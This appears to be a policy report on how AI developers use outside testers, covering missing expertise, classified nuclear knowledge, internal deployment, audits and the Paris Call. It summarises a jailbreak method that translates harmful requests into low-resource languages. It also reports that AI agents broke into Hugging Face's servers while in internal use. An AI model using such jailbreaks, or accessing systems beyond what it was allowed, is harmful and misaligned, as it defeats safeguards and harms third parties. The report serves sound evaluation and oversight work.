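| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Long virology tasks |
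| | Dyno Therapeutics | Biological prediction and design |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | SecureBio | Biological capabilities and safeguards |
| | AISI | Hacking |
| | Two experts in pandemic science | Ideas for new biological threats |
| | Seven academics | Unpublished experimental results |

Developers have good reasons to emphasize biological attacks and hacking. A biological attack could kill very large numbers of people, and hacking is relatively easy to test because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. Measuring manipulation usually requires studying people, which takes longer and requires an ethics review. But a developer's own staff are more likely to be wrong about subjects that are hard to test, so they have more to learn from outsiders about them.

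### Which people are developers not asking?

Most of the testing organisations in these tables, and both government institutes, are based in the United States or Britain. They share a working language and often know one another's methods. A specialist in Lagos or Jakarta may know about local fraud schemes, armed groups or weaknesses in laboratory security that a tester in London has never come across.

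Language matters for safeguards as well as for local knowledge. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests when they tried several of these languages on each one. The same requests rarely worked in English. Newer models probably resist this method much better, but the study shows that a team testing only in English can seriously overestimate a safeguard. OpenAI has looked for testers who speak more than one language, but the lists of testing organisations do not show which languages those organisations used.

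Some useful occupations are also missing from the lists. Biosecurity specialists can recognise a dangerous protocol, but people who teach beginners in a laboratory probably know more about where a novice would get stuck. Virologists overestimated the beginners in the 2025 novice trial, so a developer could ask these instructors to make the same predictions and see whether they do better. A fraud investigator or an election official could help test models for manipulation, and someone who runs a chemical plant would know which controls an attacker with good instructions would still have to defeat.

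Developers do consult people outside the usual fields. OpenAI invited experts in fields including anthropology, law and child safety to join its Red Teaming Network, and Anthropic's Glasswing partners include hospitals and water companies. But the partners use the model to protect their own systems, and nobody has published evidence that Anthropic asks them which other dangers they expect.

Developers also miss the knowledge of experts who decline to take part. These experts may object to a confidentiality agreement, work for an employer that forbids participation, or have no time. Developers do not publish how many people decline, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge they lose this way. Most of the experts Murray and colleagues approached for their study of cyber risk did not take part. If those people were busy investigating current attacks, the study may have missed the most recent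 knowledge. A developer could learn something about what it is missing by recording each refusal, with the person's field and reason, and publishing the totals.

### Knowledge that the law forbids sharing

Some experts would like to help but could go to prison for explaining what they know. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The restriction applies as soon as the information exists, whoever produced it. In 1979 the government temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author said he had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

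A developer's model might combine public facts into a correct and secret design detail, but staff without a clearance would not know that the detail was correct. An official who confirmed it could be breaking the law. Export rules add another difficulty, because the United States can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign employee as an export, even if the employee works in California.

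Anthropic found a partial solution with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested Claude in a secure environment. They could check its answers against classified knowledge and give Anthropic their conclusions without revealing the secrets.

Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, from August 2025, describes how the company and the NNSA then built a filter. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than, say, nuclear medicine or energy policy, and wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully read it. Anthropic turned the list into instructions for a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so it did not have to show the government its customers' messages. In those tests,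 the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. In real use it raised some, for example by flagging discussions of news from the Middle East.

Officials have to be careful even with simple feedback, because enough of it can reveal a secret. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and an official will say only whether a guess is too high or too low. Someone who always guesses the middle of the remaining range will find the number in at most ten guesses. Similarly, if a developer could ask the NNSA about thousands of individual answers, the replies might together reveal the secret. A general list of warning signs and an overall verdict reveal much less, but they also help the developer less.

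Anthropic therefore can't check whether the list is complete. The NNSA may have left out an important sign because naming it would reveal a secret. Anthropic also can't tell whether the 5% of harmful conversations its classifier missed were the least dangerous or the most. The officials could test the finished classifier on classified examples and report only a score, but Anthropic would have to trust that score. The officials would also need to repeat the test whenever the model or the filter changed much.

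The arrangement would be hard to extend to every developer. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, which could help other American companies. But a US weapons agency is unlikely to test a Chinese company's model in a secure facility and explain how to improve its safeguards, even though anyone can download some Chinese companies' models.

Secrecy can also hide which dangers a government thinks are worth testing for. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting models with selected companies only. Without seeing the framework, independent specialists cannot suggest what to add.

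### Models used inside the company

Outside testing before release can still come too late, because a developer's staff may already have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal deployment. It had given the same answer about GPT-5. Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, and xAI said the same of Grok 4. Anthropic and Google did not say which came first for their 2026 models.

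A model used inside the company that developed it may have fewer safeguards than the public version and may have access to valuable code and computing systems. It can do damage without a malicious user, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Outsiders who receive a model shortly before its public release are too late to warn the company about harm the model has already done.

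Sometimes the company's own employees have the missing knowledge. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. Executives had reportedly called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Adding outside experts would not have solved this problem unless they could reach someone who would act on their warnings.

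METR's 2026 pilot brought outsiders in earlier by having them study the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders know much less about how other developers use their models internally. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal deployment. Such an evaluation would be harder than testing before release, because a model under development changes often and has no launch date. A developer could instead require an outside test before it gives a new model certain powers, such as unrestricted internet access or permission to change important code.

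### Dangers nobody has thought to ask about

Developers also need to find dangers outside the subjects on their lists, but most scored close to zero in 2025 on written commitments to search for them. In 2026, AISI did some open-ended testing of Claude Opus 4.7, but mainly as part of its cybersecurity work. The outside researchers who tested GPT-5.5 also explored freely, but within biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Open-ended testing within a few subjects is unlikely to reveal that a model has become dangerously good at something else.

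Developers could roughly estimate how many hazards they are missing with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams explore the model separately, and the developer compares their findings. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and ten are found by both. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its 15 findings imply a total of about 30. The teams found 25 different hazards between them, so about five remain. If only three findings had overlapped, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 68 still to find.

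The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find, and neither assumption would hold exactly. Two teams of English-speaking virologists would probably find many of the same hazards, and the large overlap would make the model look better understood than it is. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If even similar teams report mostly different hazards, the developer should keep looking.

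The developer also needs a place to record findings that fit none of its categories. Otherwise, staff may file an unfamiliar danger under the closest existing category or discard it.

### What would the White House accord change?

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord could give the public more reason to trust the companies' safeguards, but it may add little to what they know about dangerous capabilities.

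Mascellino describes four layers of oversight in the accord. The company uses internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. The company is therefore still responsible for finding out what its models can do.

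An auditor might confirm that a developer ran all its planned biology tests, that its filters blocked the right requests, and that staff investigated every alert. The developer could pass the audit even if its tests overlooked a new ability. In a capability evaluation, evaluators test the model itself to find out what somebody could do with it if the safeguards failed. They could find that the developer needs a control it doesn't have.

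The filters on the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra blocked every request in SecureBio's benchmark on getting round biosecurity controls, so an auditor who checked only the complete product would have found nothing wrong. SecureBio tested a version without the filters and discovered that the model itself hardly ever refused. To find the same fault, an auditor would need similar access and someone who knew what to try.

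Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire specialists to attack its safeguards while another paid a firm to review a narrow set of documents, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points out. A good audit probably needs both of the groups Desai distinguishes: technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine an organisation's controls and evidence.

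The timetable makes the auditors' work harder. According to Stan, the companies must announce a roadmap for their technical safety controls by 31 December, but the minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on 31 December would have to wait a month to learn which standards to check. The auditors' methods may also become outdated quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

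The government has announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Duball reports that Trump also told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He described the problem fairly, but the accord does not specify how much access the auditors should get.

Illinois will go further by requiring yearly audits from 2028. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. However, these audits also check whether the developer has met its obligations under the law, including those concerning its own safety framework. If the framework leaves out manipulation, a developer could comply fully and still know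 very little about its model's ability to manipulate people.

### What would the Paris Call change?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, deals more directly with capabilities. Its full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to supporting evaluations by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This support should also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already invites a few testers could reasonably claim it need not change anything.

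Other parts of the declaration could help more. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming methods and test results. If they did, small developers could learn from tests they couldn't afford to run, and specialists anywhere could see what the tests had left out. The declaration also supports making evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders", a phrase broad enough to cover outside testers.

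The declaration's common framework would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. This could bring more attention to chemical and radiological risks. Manipulation, which already gets the least outside testing, is not on the list.

The declaration commits developers to being able to shut down their models during training and internal use, but does not specifically require outside testing at those stages. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

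The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Mistral could therefore be a useful test of whether the declaration has any effect, because the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral's leading model. It would be new for the company to name outside evaluators for its next major model and publish some of their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements and already use outside testers, so a better sign of change there would be testing in neglected subjects or before models are widely used inside the company. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are among the developers whose outside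 testing is least well known, have signed neither agreement.
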